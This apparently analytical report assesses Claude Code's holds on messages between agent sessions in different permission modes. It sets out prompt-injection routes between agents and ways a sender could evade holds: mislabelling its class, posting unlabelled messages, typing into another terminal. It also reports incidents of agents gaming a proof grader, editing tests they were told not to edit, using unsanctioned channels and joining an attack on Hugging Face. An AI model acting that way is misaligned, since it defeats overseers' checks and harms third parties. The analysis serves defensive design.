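The main risk to B is a bad message that sounds like ordinary work. A has been writing about tables and migrations all day, so if it passes on an injected request in its own words, the request will probably sound like another migration step. B may also be more likely to comply with a message that claims rank. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that agents given a lower-status role complied with unsafe requests more often than agents given a higher-status one. A's permission mode gives it no rank over B, but A can still introduce itself as the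 migration lead.

The point at which text arrives can matter more than its wording. *CARI* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent met the same malicious text in three places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the attack 2% of the time when the text was in a static file, 58% when it was in a log from a running program, and 98% when it arrived as diagnostic feedback. For GPT-5.4-mini the rates were 9%, 36% and 93%.

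None of these texts was a message from another agent, but A's message could reach B in similar circumstances. B's model reads messages between tool calls, so a message offering an explanation and a fix might arrive just after the payments tests have failed. The same message might have no effect on B if it arrived an hour earlier, while B was editing documentation. No single number can therefore describe how often B follows bad messages, and the 30% in the earlier comparison could be much too high or much too low.

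### Newer models and false reports

More recent models seem harder to fool with a false claim of permission. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash programming tasks with a contradictory test that no correct fix could pass, and told them not to edit the tests. In some runs the model learned that another agent had edited the test anyway, with or without being punished for it. In others it read a forged note saying that a principal had authorised the edit.

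Across all the settings, the models edited the test in three of the 52 runs with a forged authorisation and in none of the 104 runs with news of another agent's behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 never edited the test. GPT-5.6 Sol made two of the edits, both when it had a full shell, and Gemini made the third, which it undid on its next turn.

These results are encouraging about messages that claim to authorise something, such as A telling B that the developer has approved a deployment. But each combination of model and setting had only two to seven runs, and the news and forged notes were in the first user message rather than in a message from another agent. Most runs also included an instruction not to treat another agent's behaviour as permission, though the models also made no edits after news of another agent in the 30 runs without it. The experiment didn't test harmful requests that looked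 like part of the model's job.

Zhang also had groups of three agents work on the same tasks with a shared message board. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually looked at the relevant code before they agreed or changed course. That habit would protect B from a false claim about a table, since B can query the database, but not from a false claim about what the developer said in A's window, which B can't look up.

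False reports are a harder test than forged permissions because they don't have to contain an improper request. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the model wasn't warned that any of them might lie. The reports overlapped, so the model could detect the lies by checking the reports against each other. When the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

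B is worse off than the models in that test because it has one report of the migration instead of four. Unless it queries the database, it has nothing to compare with A's claim that the migration succeeded.

Telling B to doubt everything would cause the opposite mistake, rejecting true information. Anthropic also tested groups of four agents in which the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong choice and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. Single agents with all the facts were almost always right. The name tenant_id is such a fact, because A knows it and B's older files contradict it.

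Agents can also readily adopt a bad idea when it serves a goal they already have. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents in the group used exploits that other agents had shared on a message board, and there is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the attack. They didn't need orders to use the exploits, because the exploits helped with what they were already doing. B wants its tests to pass, so a tip from A on getting round a failing check might persuade it even if an order wouldn't.

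### A sender with a good record

B may have received 20 accurate messages from A before the library's file takes over A. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how a good record like this changes a model's behaviour, using a game in which a player has to give something up to check a colleague's work.

Four agents have to escape from a room by giving a four-part password, and each knows only one part. An agent can pay a coin to see the puzzle behind another part and solve it itself. If an agent volunteers the correct password, all surviving agents escape. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth is a script, so Chen can decide when it gives a wrong answer.

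Some models check often by default. To account for this, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that starts every game with no record of earlier ones. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
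| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable partner, the four more capable models checked roughly 60% to 85% less than their memoryless versions. The two smaller models changed much less. When the partner made a single mistake in the first game, most of the models checked more through the ten correct games that followed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never reduced its checking. Claude Sonnet 4.6's total checking was the same with or without the early mistake, an exception that Chen's summary doesn't mention.

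The closest match to a sender that turns bad is a partner that was right for three games, wrong for two and then right again. Opus's checks rose from 1.3 to 2.5 per game and Sonnet's from 2.2 to 2.9, still well below the 4.9 and 5.3 of their memoryless versions. These averages leave out the two games with wrong answers but include the three before them, so they probably understate how suspicious the models were afterwards. Suspicion also took longer to fade than trust took to form, especially when two mistakes came close together.

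If B treats A the same way, A's first bad message will arrive when B is checking least. If B would verify 80% of a stranger's claims, a reduction of 60% to 85% would leave it verifying between 12% and 32% of A's. The attacker would benefit from the trust A had already earned through honest work that morning.

B might not become suspicious afterwards either. In the game, a wrong answer eventually becomes apparent when a volunteer dies or two agents disagree about a puzzle, but a successful injection may leave no sign that B could connect with A. If B does notice, the slow recovery of trust becomes a problem, since B may keep doubting A after the developer has removed the file and restarted the migration.

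Some of the evidence is thin. Chen ran only five series of games per model with the reliable partner and ten with each unreliable one. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and the partner made mistakes without trying to deceive anyone. The game also rewards agents for acting quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept checking everyone, had the lowest scores, and 99% of its agents' deaths came from rounds when nobody volunteered. A payments service can usually wait longer for an answer than a group of agents in a locked room, so more checking might work better there.

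### What developers catch

If B's model acts on a bad message, the developer is the next safeguard. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee programming agents. All used agents at least weekly for professional work, 12 used them daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

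Besides answering prompts, these developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results afterwards. The earlier estimate of how many harmful requests B carries out counted only refusals at a prompt, so it leaves out whatever a developer catches later. A developer who later catches a bad edit to the payments code can often still undo it, but can't recover a deleted table that has no backup.

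The developers also found it hard to review code that an agent had written, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this oversight as efficient rather than perfect. If A gives B a wrong description of the new table and B writes both the code and its tests from that description, the tests may pass and give the developer little reason to look further.

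The interviews record what experienced people say they do, so they don't measure how often those people miss something. The interviewees were heavy users at well-resourced companies, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble. An inexperienced developer who can't judge a database command may have to rely mostly on B's explanation of it.

B's explanation can mislead experts too. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which planted text convinced three coding agents that a project's maintainer had left a fix in a comment. The agents asked for approval before running the attacker's command, so the developer saw the real command, but with the false explanation that the maintainer had recommended it. The paper's conclusion that users would probably approve is plausible, but it wasn't tested on any users.

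How often developers click "approve" is a poor measure of how careful they are. If 1% of B's proposed commands are harmful, a developer who refuses only those commands approves 99% of prompts, and one who never reads the prompts approves 100%. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to plant harmful commands and count how many the developer refuses. Turning on automatic approval is also ambiguous, because the developer may be tired of prompts or may have put the agent in a container where it can do no harm.

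### The hold as one more approval

Holding A's message for approval gives the developer who already answers B's prompts another decision to make, in some ways a harder one. It doesn't add a second reviewer.

| | Held message | Permission prompt |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| What the developer sees | A sender's name and a preview | A command and a short description |
| What they have to predict | What B might do after reading the text | What the command will do |
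| Where the danger can hide | Past the end of the preview, or in a false statement that looks routine | In a false description, or in a script that the command runs |
| What one approval covers | Text that can influence B for the rest of the session | One command, or all commands of that kind |

The sender's name helps only if the developer can rely on it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack in which injected text makes an agent label its output as the work of a "Security Auditor", and the interface then displays that output as trusted advice. A true name can also mislead, because the developer knows A as the session that runs the migration, and that name stays the same after A reads a hostile file.

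The dialog also gives the developer very little reason to be suspicious. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, analyses a supervisor who can't see what a machine sees. In one example, a warehouse robot has noticed that a shelf is about to collapse. The supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance of some such hazard. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one costs her 840, so going ahead has an expected value of

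0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

Because this is positive, she lets the robot proceed even if it asks her first. She stops it only if she understands that the robot asks when it has seen something wrong.

Claude Code's holds don't work as that kind of warning, because they don't depend on what the message contains. In the earlier invented numbers, 2% of A's messages were bad, and each bad one cost an average of 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 hours, or 72 minutes. Suppose a good message saves the developer 10 minutes. Approving a message without reading it is then worth

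0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 72 ≈ 8.4 minutes

A developer who can't tell good previews from bad ones should therefore approve everything, and the hold then prevents nothing. The same is true of B's messages to A, where approving blindly gains about 6 minutes per message. The earlier estimate that Claude Code's default prevents 84 hours of harm depends on the developer rejecting every bad message, which requires previews that show which ones are bad.

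A hold can even do harm if it wears the developer out. Let h be the share of bad held messages that the developer rejects. As before, p is the share of harmful requests that would raise a prompt in B, and r the share of those prompts that the developer refuses. If B's model agrees to the request, the share that still gets through is

(1 − h)(1 − pr)

With p and r both at 0.9 and no hold, 19% gets through. A hold with h at 0.2 lowers this to about 15%. But if the extra dialogs make the developer less careful, so that r falls to 0.8, the share rises to 22%, which is worse than with no hold. The developer would also miss more harmful commands unrelated to messages. The formula probably overstates the hold's benefit, because it treats the two decisions as independent. A developer who has just approved A's note about cleaning up old tables may be less surprised when B proposes to delete one.

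So a hold on messages to B is worth having only if it appears rarely or is easier to judge than the prompts that follow it. If A sends B three messages on a day when B shows 80 prompts, the holds add less than 4% to the developer's decisions. With a dozen sessions that message B often, holds would no longer be rare.

Messages to A are different because A shows no prompts afterwards, so the hold may be the only moment when a person can intervene. Even if the developer rejects only a fifth of the bad messages, that prevents a fifth of the harm, which nobody would otherwise have stopped. This is a reason to focus the developer's attention on messages to bypassing sessions, including those from other bypassing sessions, which Claude Code delivers without holding them for approval.

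Blocking messages outright requires no action from the developer, so a defender of the upward block can avoid this problem by removing the option to approve messages. A rule based on relationships can keep approvals rare by requiring them only on a few risky links, such as the one from A to the session that deploys the payments service. The matching-class rule is less able to limit approvals this way because it ignores how harmless a particular pair may be.

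### A trial that varies supervision

None of these experiments varies how closely a person supervised the sender, which is the only factor that a rule based on supervision classes uses. In a direct trial, researchers would send B the same messages in every run and change only whether they came from a prompting or a bypassing session. They would disclose the sender's class to B's model and the developer in some runs but not in others. They would count deleted tables and deployments of faulty code, with and without a hold dialog.

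That would show how the receiver reacts to the sender's class, but not whether bypassing sessions send more bad messages. Testing that would require the senders to write their own messages after reading a planted file, some with a developer approving their actions and some without.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the ones so far. Researchers would need about 290 runs in each group to distinguish a model that follows 30% of bad messages from one that follows 20%, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Runs that involve only models are cheap enough for this. Runs with developers cost far more, and people who know they are in a security experiment will probably read each prompt more carefully than usual.

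## Whether a permission mode measures supervision, and who vouches for it

A trial comparing messages from prompting and bypassing sessions would still depend on what those two labels mean. Holding messages sent between classes protects less than it seems to if the permission mode is a poor guide to how closely anyone checks a session, or if senders can misstate their class.

### The six permission modes

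Claude Code checks each action against the developer's rules, which can allow it, forbid it or require a prompt. The modes differ mainly in what happens to an action that no rule covers. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes, one of which can fall in either class.

| Mode | What happens to an action that no rule covers | Class |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Manual ("default" in the settings) | Reading goes ahead; a person decides on most other actions | Prompting |
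| acceptEdits | File edits and common file commands go ahead in the working folder; a person decides on most other actions | Prompting |
| plan | Edits wait until a person approves the plan; a classifier or a person decides on commands | Prompting |
| plan, in an interactive terminal where bypassing is available | It goes ahead | Bypassing |
| auto | Reading and edits in the working folder go ahead; a classifier decides on most other actions | Prompting |
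| dontAsk | Reading goes ahead; the software refuses most other actions | Prompting |
| bypassPermissions | It goes ahead, with a few exceptions | Bypassing |

Manual mode comes closest to what most people mean by supervision, though its permission prompts cover what B does and not what it reads. A person doesn't have to answer those prompts, because developers who build their own programs on Claude Code can have a function answer them instead. If that function approves every request, a Manual session works almost like one that bypasses permissions.

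In dontAsk mode, the session never asks anyone for approval. It is a fairly safe receiver, because a message from A can only get it to do things the developer has already allowed. As a sender, it is supervised no more closely than A. The matching-class rule uses one label for both roles, so the rule treats this session like one whose developer reads every command.

Plan mode belongs in the bypassing class when it runs in an interactive terminal where bypassing is available, although its name misleadingly suggests caution. Anthropic explains that in this setting Claude Code tells the model to plan without editing but doesn't enforce the ban, so if the model tries to edit a file, the edit goes ahead without a prompt. In the VS Code extension and in non-interactive runs, Claude Code does enforce the ban, and plan mode counts as prompting.

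The line between the classes therefore separates sessions with some check on most actions from sessions with almost none. It doesn't show whether a person is watching. Anthropic has also charted the modes on scales of autonomy and security, which shows differences that two classes can't.

Even a bypassing session can have its actions checked. A developer's rules forbidding an action still apply, and so do hooks, which are scripts that can inspect an action and block it. A developer could have a hook examine every command A proposes, and A would still count as bypassing.

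Conversely, a Manual session may rarely prompt the developer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It says 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If those are shares of all active terminal users, almost half could have a Manual session that runs any program without asking, or about a quarter if they are shares of the users who had written a rule. When a developer answers a prompt with "don't ask again", the saved rule usually applies to later sessions in the same repository too, so B may start a new session with permissions that the developer granted weeks before.

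### Auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). It became the default on several plans that August, and by November it was the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. A typical session in the prompting class now shows its developer few prompts. A second model, the classifier, reviews most commands and network requests, and Claude Code resumes asking the developer only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. A non-interactive run usually has nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't happen.

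Anthropic's own tests suggest that it would be a mistake to define supervision as a person's attention and so move auto mode to the bypassing class. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran.) The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

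On these figures, Manual mode is 14 percentage points better than no check, and auto mode is 75 points better than Manual, so the larger gap is between two modes in the prompting class. The result also lowers the earlier estimate of how well B's prompts protect it. If 90% of harmful requests raise a prompt and the developer refuses 13.6% of those, B carries out 88% as many harmful requests as A, rather than a fifth as many.

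This evidence is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers weren't working on their own code. A developer may read a command more carefully when it touches a payments database they are responsible for, and may know things they never typed into the conversation. The dangerous commands were also obvious. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. But the testers would have to be very unrepresentative for Manual mode to do better.

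The case for holding A's messages also depends on sessions that bypass checks being worse sources. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With checks bypassed, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models and each faced all 720 attempts, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which is too few to show that the mode made any difference.

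For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the rates were 5.83% with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. So a receiver may learn a good deal from a sender's mode if the sender's model is easy to hijack, but very little if it is hard to hijack. The attacks were tuned against the older Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks tuned against the newer models might succeed more often.

### Review of outgoing messages

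Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.222 Major Updates* (2026) lists auto mode's review of outgoing messages among that release's improvements. Anthropic applies the same review in plan mode while the classifier is reviewing commands.

The review's ability to catch problems depends on what the classifier sees. Anthropic shows it the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the session's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Text planted in a file therefore can't reach the classifier directly. But if B, running in auto mode, reports that the payments tests passed, the classifier can't check the report against the tests' output. The classifier is better able to notice a message that goes beyond what the developer asked for or reveals a password.

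A Manual session on the same machine sends its messages without this review or a prompt. So of two prompting sessions, only the one without a person in charge has its messages reviewed. Sessions in acceptEdits and dontAsk modes skip the review too, and Claude Code delivers their messages and those of Manual sessions to B at once. This makes the hold on A's messages hard to defend as a substitute for the review that bypassing sessions skip.

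### A claim that pays to be false

Anthropic's wording of the default is that a sender "identifies itself" as bypassing prompts. A message with that claim is held at B but delivered at D, so a dishonest sender would omit the claim when writing to B and include it when writing to D. If it didn't know the receiver's class, it could send the request twice, once with the claim and once without. One version would get through either way, though the held one might alert the developer.

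Whether this matters depends on how far an attack on the sender has gone. Claude's model writes only the text of a message, and Claude Code presumably adds the class. If the library's file has only led A's model to repeat a false statement, the label on A's message is still true, and B's software holds the message. Self-declaration works in this case, which is probably the most common one.

It stops working when planted text gets A to run a program, because a program can post to B's inbox without a class label, and B accepts such posts. Unlabelled messages are easiest to send from A because it runs any command without asking, yet A is also the session whose honest label B most needs.

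An attacker who can run programs as the developer can also harm B in other ways, such as by editing its files. So a more reliable label would add little protection on a machine where everything runs under one account without barriers, but it would add more where a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what commands can reach) keeps A's commands away from B's files. Claude Code's sandbox has a setting that controls whether commands inside it can reach an inbox.

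Only the sender's half of the default has this weakness, because D's software can check D's own mode. If the software held every message to a bypassing session, no sender could avoid the hold with a false claim. A downward block can likewise protect every bypassing receiver by treating all senders as prompting ones, but an upward block needs information about the sender.

### What the inbox checks prove

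Claude Code does verify some facts about senders on the same machine.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Only one user account can reach the inbox | The sender runs under the developer's account | Which session or script it is, and who checked it |
| Process evidence | The receiving session started the program that sent the message | What the program read, and who wrote its code |
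| Session token | The sender has a secret that the session gives to programs it starts | Whether another program has obtained the secret |

On 25 August 2026, Crosley found that only his account could read or write the inbox files on his own machine. That keeps out a colleague on a shared computer, but A, B and D all pass the check, and so would a malicious script the developer had started by accident.

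Process evidence comes from the operating system's record of which program started which. Anthropic can use it on Linux even after the sending program has exited, but on macOS only while that program is running. This evidence isn't available on Windows or in some containers, so the sending program has to present the session token instead.

Neither check concerns supervision, and untrustworthy text can pass both. Suppose A runs the library's test suite, and code in one of the tests posts to A's inbox that the 3,000 payment records with no tenant are test data and safe to delete. Because A started the test suite, Claude Code can verify the sender and deliver the message without asking. By default, it would hold the same message if B sent it. This is most dangerous when the tests run inside a sandbox that can reach the inbox and A runs outside it, because the message then lets the library's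 code influence a program with more access than it has.

### A change of mode after the reading

A session reports its class when it sends a message. Suppose A reads the library's file at 2:00 while bypassing prompts, and the developer switches A to Manual mode at 3:00. If A sends a message at 3:05, B receives it immediately because it comes from a prompting session, even though A's context still contains the file and everything A did because of it.

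Under Biba's low-water mark, A's level would have stayed down. Claude Code could borrow the idea by having each session report the loosest class it has ever been in. Let c(u) be 1 if the session was bypassing at time u and 0 if it was prompting. The software now sends c(now), and it would instead send

max c(u), over all times u since the conversation began

This needs no judgement and almost no computation. But a session that bypassed prompts for five minutes would count as bypassing until the developer closed it, so all its later messages to prompting sessions would wait for approval. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, so this could affect many sessions.

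The developer can also lose track of a session's mode. Anthropic's web and phone apps show the mode of a session running on the developer's own machine, but the session never reports that it is bypassing permissions. Someone who checks A from a phone may still see the previous mode.

### Text that passes through another session

Suppose the developer approves a message from A to C, the prompting session that can run database commands without asking. C then includes A's claim in a summary for B, which Claude Code delivers because B and C are both prompting sessions. The developer's one approval has in effect opened all the prompting sessions to A's text, though the dialog showed only C as the receiver.

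A subagent can also make a message's source unclear. Its message arrives under the name of the session that launched it, and only the text identifies the subagent. While B is in Manual mode, it can launch a subagent in acceptEdits or auto mode, so the developer may never have seen the work behind a message that bears B's name. If A leaves its claim in a shared file instead of sending a message, B reads the claim with no class attached.

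To close these gaps, a message would have to carry the class of every session whose text may have influenced it. C's software can't identify which sentences in C's summary came from A, so it would have to mark everything C wrote after reading A's message. Gregory and colleagues measured this label creep. With a dozen sessions exchanging summaries, most messages might soon carry the bypassing label, and the hold would apply to nearly all of them.

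### What a better label would report

B's developer mostly wants to know what A has read and whether a person or an automated check has reviewed its work. Claude Code has a record of A's tool calls, so it could report whether A has opened a web page or third-party code since its conversation began. That would be a more direct sign of danger than the permission mode, although it would miss hostile text that the developer had pasted in or that arrived in an ordinary project file.

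Claude Code already has something like the second half. When a subagent finishes in auto mode, the classifier reviews everything it did. If the review raises a concern, Anthropic puts a security warning in front of the subagent's results. If a separate safety check prevents the review, the results carry a warning that the work is unreviewed and untrusted. A message from A could carry a similar warning describing how the software checked that particular piece of work.

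Recent human attention is another possible signal, which Claude Code uses in the desktop app's Code tab. A session there can send only a limited number of messages to the developer's other sessions before it must wait for the developer to type again. Anthropic raised the limit from 10 to 20 on 9 November 2026. The limit stops two unattended sessions from messaging each other indefinitely, but the developer can type "carry on" without having read any of the 20 messages.

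Credentials and sandboxing matter mainly on the receiving side. D's software can check whether D holds the key to the live payments service and whether a sandbox limits D's commands. It could hold messages on that basis without any information from the sender.

Someone other than the sender has to vouch for facts about it. Attestation does this with a signed statement from a component that the sender can't alter. A session's own signature isn't enough, because another program under the same account may be able to copy its key. The cryptographic evidence in *Delegation Without Trust* would prove that the developer had authorised A's task, but not that anyone had checked A's commands.

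Anthropic's servers could attest to part of this. In many auto mode sessions, Anthropic now runs the classifier's review on the server, so the server has a record of which actions it approved and could in principle sign a statement listing them. Messages between sessions on one machine, which currently don't pass through the server, would then depend on it. The scheme would also fail where a company's own gateway drops the review results.

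Manual mode would be harder to attest, because a program can answer the prompts. Requiring the developer to touch a hardware key for each approval would prevent that. At three seconds a touch, 80 prompts a day would take four minutes. Each touch would prove that a person was present, but not that they would catch a dangerous command, since 86% of the paid testers approved one.

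## What holding or blocking messages costs

Holding messages would do some harm even if every sender reported its class accurately. When B's software holds A's news about tenant_id and nobody approves it, B keeps writing code for the old table. With the earlier invented numbers, the developer loses about 8 minutes on balance for each message from A that expires unread, because most messages are harmless and useful. Greater harm can follow, because a developer may switch off the check altogether, or agents may find another way to communicate that nobody is watching.

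### Expired messages and the blanket "accept"

*cc-peer*, an open-source program since archived in favour of a successor, posts messages to Claude Code sessions on other machines. Its maintainer says one of Claude Code's defaults "surprises people": a worker that skips permission prompts holds messages from a script, because the script can't identify itself as skipping them too. A held message expires after five minutes if nobody approves it. The sender sees only that the program posted the message, so they may assume it arrived.

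These messages have no stated class and go to a bypassing session, so they aren't upward messages. A's message to B has a better chance of getting through, because B usually has a developer at the keyboard, but it also expires if the developer is away. The maintainer's account also narrows one weakness of self-declared classes. If a script can't claim to bypass prompts, a program can reach B by hiding its class but can't reach D by lying about it.

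The usual remedy is to set crossSessionInbound to "accept" for the worker. The maintainer warns that putting this in the user's own settings file opens every session that user runs, which here would include B. It also affects sessions already running. In the maintainer's test, two sessions up for 4 and 144 hours each accepted a message within about three seconds, with no dialog. A command-line flag on the worker avoids this. The maintainer also suggests using project settings, but that shouldn't work because, according to Anthropic's documentation, a project file can only make the rule stricter.

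A strict default can therefore leave a developer with less protection than a mild one. In the earlier comparison, Claude Code's default prevented 84 hours of harm. Setting "accept" only on the bypassing workers keeps the hold on messages from A to B and prevents 24 hours of harm. Setting it for every session prevents none. If the default had held only messages from A to B, workers would never have dropped a message, and developers would have had little reason to change the setting. Even if none of them changed it, the stricter default would prevent more harm on average unless more than 71% of developers responded to it by setting "accept" for every session, and nobody has published how many do.

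Some workarounds are worse than "accept". For example, a script can type text directly into another session's terminal. The maintainer of *cc-peer* notes that Claude Code can't distinguish this text from the developer's own typing, so the text could even answer a permission prompt.

### Carrying messages by hand

Unratified's *The Human Served as the Protocol* describes how a developer spent about six weeks copying every message by hand between three Claude Code instances on separate machines. The arrangement worked, and failures along the way led to a better message format, but the agents could exchange information only as fast as a person could paste it. The developer eventually automated the exchange.

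Copying gives a person a chance to read each message. But if the developer pastes A's message into B's prompt, B's model receives it as the user's words, without the usual notice that it came from another session. An instruction from the library's file would then have more authority than if Claude Code had delivered A's message. The developer can avoid this by typing only the fact that B needs.

Files often work better than messages. *My design record ruled out agent-to-agent messaging* describes a system that gathers one daily briefing from sessions working on several jobs. One evening, a session messaged another that had stopped listening two hours earlier, and the software reported success. Two days later, the same step found no session to message. The information still arrived both times, in files that the sessions wrote when their owner worked in them. The system had a fixed list of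 jobs, so a missing file showed which job hadn't run.

Those messages failed because nobody was there to receive them, not because of a rule about supervision. But if Claude Code holds A's message, a file can still carry the same information, along with any injected text. The more easily a file can replace the message, the less harm holding it does and the less protection it gives.

Holding or blocking messages does more harm when agents need each other's results to make progress. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports that communicating agents did better on a physics problem than isolated agents with the same instructions, quota and tools. It attributes the advantage to covering more ground, combining results and building on each other's findings. The groups had 5 to 48 agents and the comparison appears to use only two isolated ones, so some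 of the advantage may come from having more agents. Bigger groups didn't always do better. Groups of 5 and 48 scored 16.3 and 16.1 in one set of runs, and 7.1 and 10.8 in another.

How much a developer with six prompting and six bypassing sessions loses depends on how they divide the work. If each class has its own project, sessions rarely need to message the other class. If A changes the database and B writes the code that uses it, the most useful messages are the ones Claude Code holds.

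### DeepMind's hundred agents

Restricting messages can also make it harder to discover problems. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its own isolated environment. They could communicate through a public board, direct messages and a shared library. When the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for other agents to study. The agents' instructions forbade cheating, but only the grader enforced the rule.

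The agents legitimately solved 37 conjectures in just under an hour. One agent then found that the grader would accept proofs that redefined the symbols in a conjecture to make it trivially true. Other agents came across these false proofs while browsing the library for good techniques and copied the method. Within half an hour, the grader had accepted false proofs of the remaining 34 conjectures.

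About 9% of the agents cheated readily, and another 5% refused at first but cheated later. Some had seen that nobody punished the cheats. The first accepted answer also closed a problem to everyone else, so honest agents were running out of problems to solve. Most agents (62%) never noticed the cheating.

The remaining 24% objected, although nobody had asked them to look for cheating. One audited the library and told three other agents that the proofs contained no mathematics. Another tested the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. The Indian Express reports that agents also proposed fixes for the grader. The channels let agents expose the cheating, but their complaints went to a feedback address that nobody monitored during the run, so no one who could fix the grader saw them in time to stop it.

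The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. It seems right about the audit, since the agents found the fraud by reading each other's proofs. It is only partly right about the cheating. One agent discovered the flaw by itself and could have cheated without any channel, but others learned the method from the library, so isolation would probably have reduced the cheating.

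DeepMind's researchers also argue that depriving agents of legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels", as quoted by The Indian Express. They recommend channels that people can monitor and audit. But the agents in the study had legitimate channels, so it didn't test what they would have done without them. Support for the claim has to come from incidents elsewhere. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an incident in which researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the board to communicate during a web-retrieval task.

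### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a more serious case. OpenAI had turned off some of its models' usual safeguards to test how well they could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, which evaluates AI models. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and warn that they may have missed some errors.

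Isolation may have failed because the agents had no approved channel. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first note between agents to May, when one asked the others for a missing file. In early July, OpenAI's staff cleared the message board while fixing the service that hosted it, and by 8 July agents had created a new one. They communicated mostly about tasks they were stuck on. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

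An official channel might not have solved the problem, though. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the improvised channels to training in which agents had an official collaboration tool. The tool was off during these tests, but the agents had already learned that working together was useful. Having a channel in training may have led them to look for one in the tests. OpenAI's tool also connects agents working on the same task, while many agents on the board had different tasks and were looking for a general way to cheat the test.

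The other reading is that free communication made the harm possible. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the board was critical and let agents do things that even a long-running agent probably couldn't have done alone. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because attacking Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

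OpenAI quotes agents that refused to join the attack and reports that some took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined it.

The second reading has stronger evidence, because the records show that messages changed what agents did. The first depends on a guess about how the agents would have behaved with an official channel. Both could be true. Agents may have built a hidden channel because they had no official one, and what they shared there explains much of the damage.

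Better monitoring might have prevented the attack under either reading. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but no such monitoring was running on these tests. An internal team had noticed activity on the board in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't understand its significance.

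### Whether either case bears on upward messages

The agents in each incident all belonged to the same supervision class. As far as the accounts show, neither a person nor a classifier approved their actions one by one. If they had been Claude Code sessions, they would presumably all have counted as bypassing, and the default would have delivered their messages without a hold. So the incidents are better evidence about messages from A to D than about messages from A to B.

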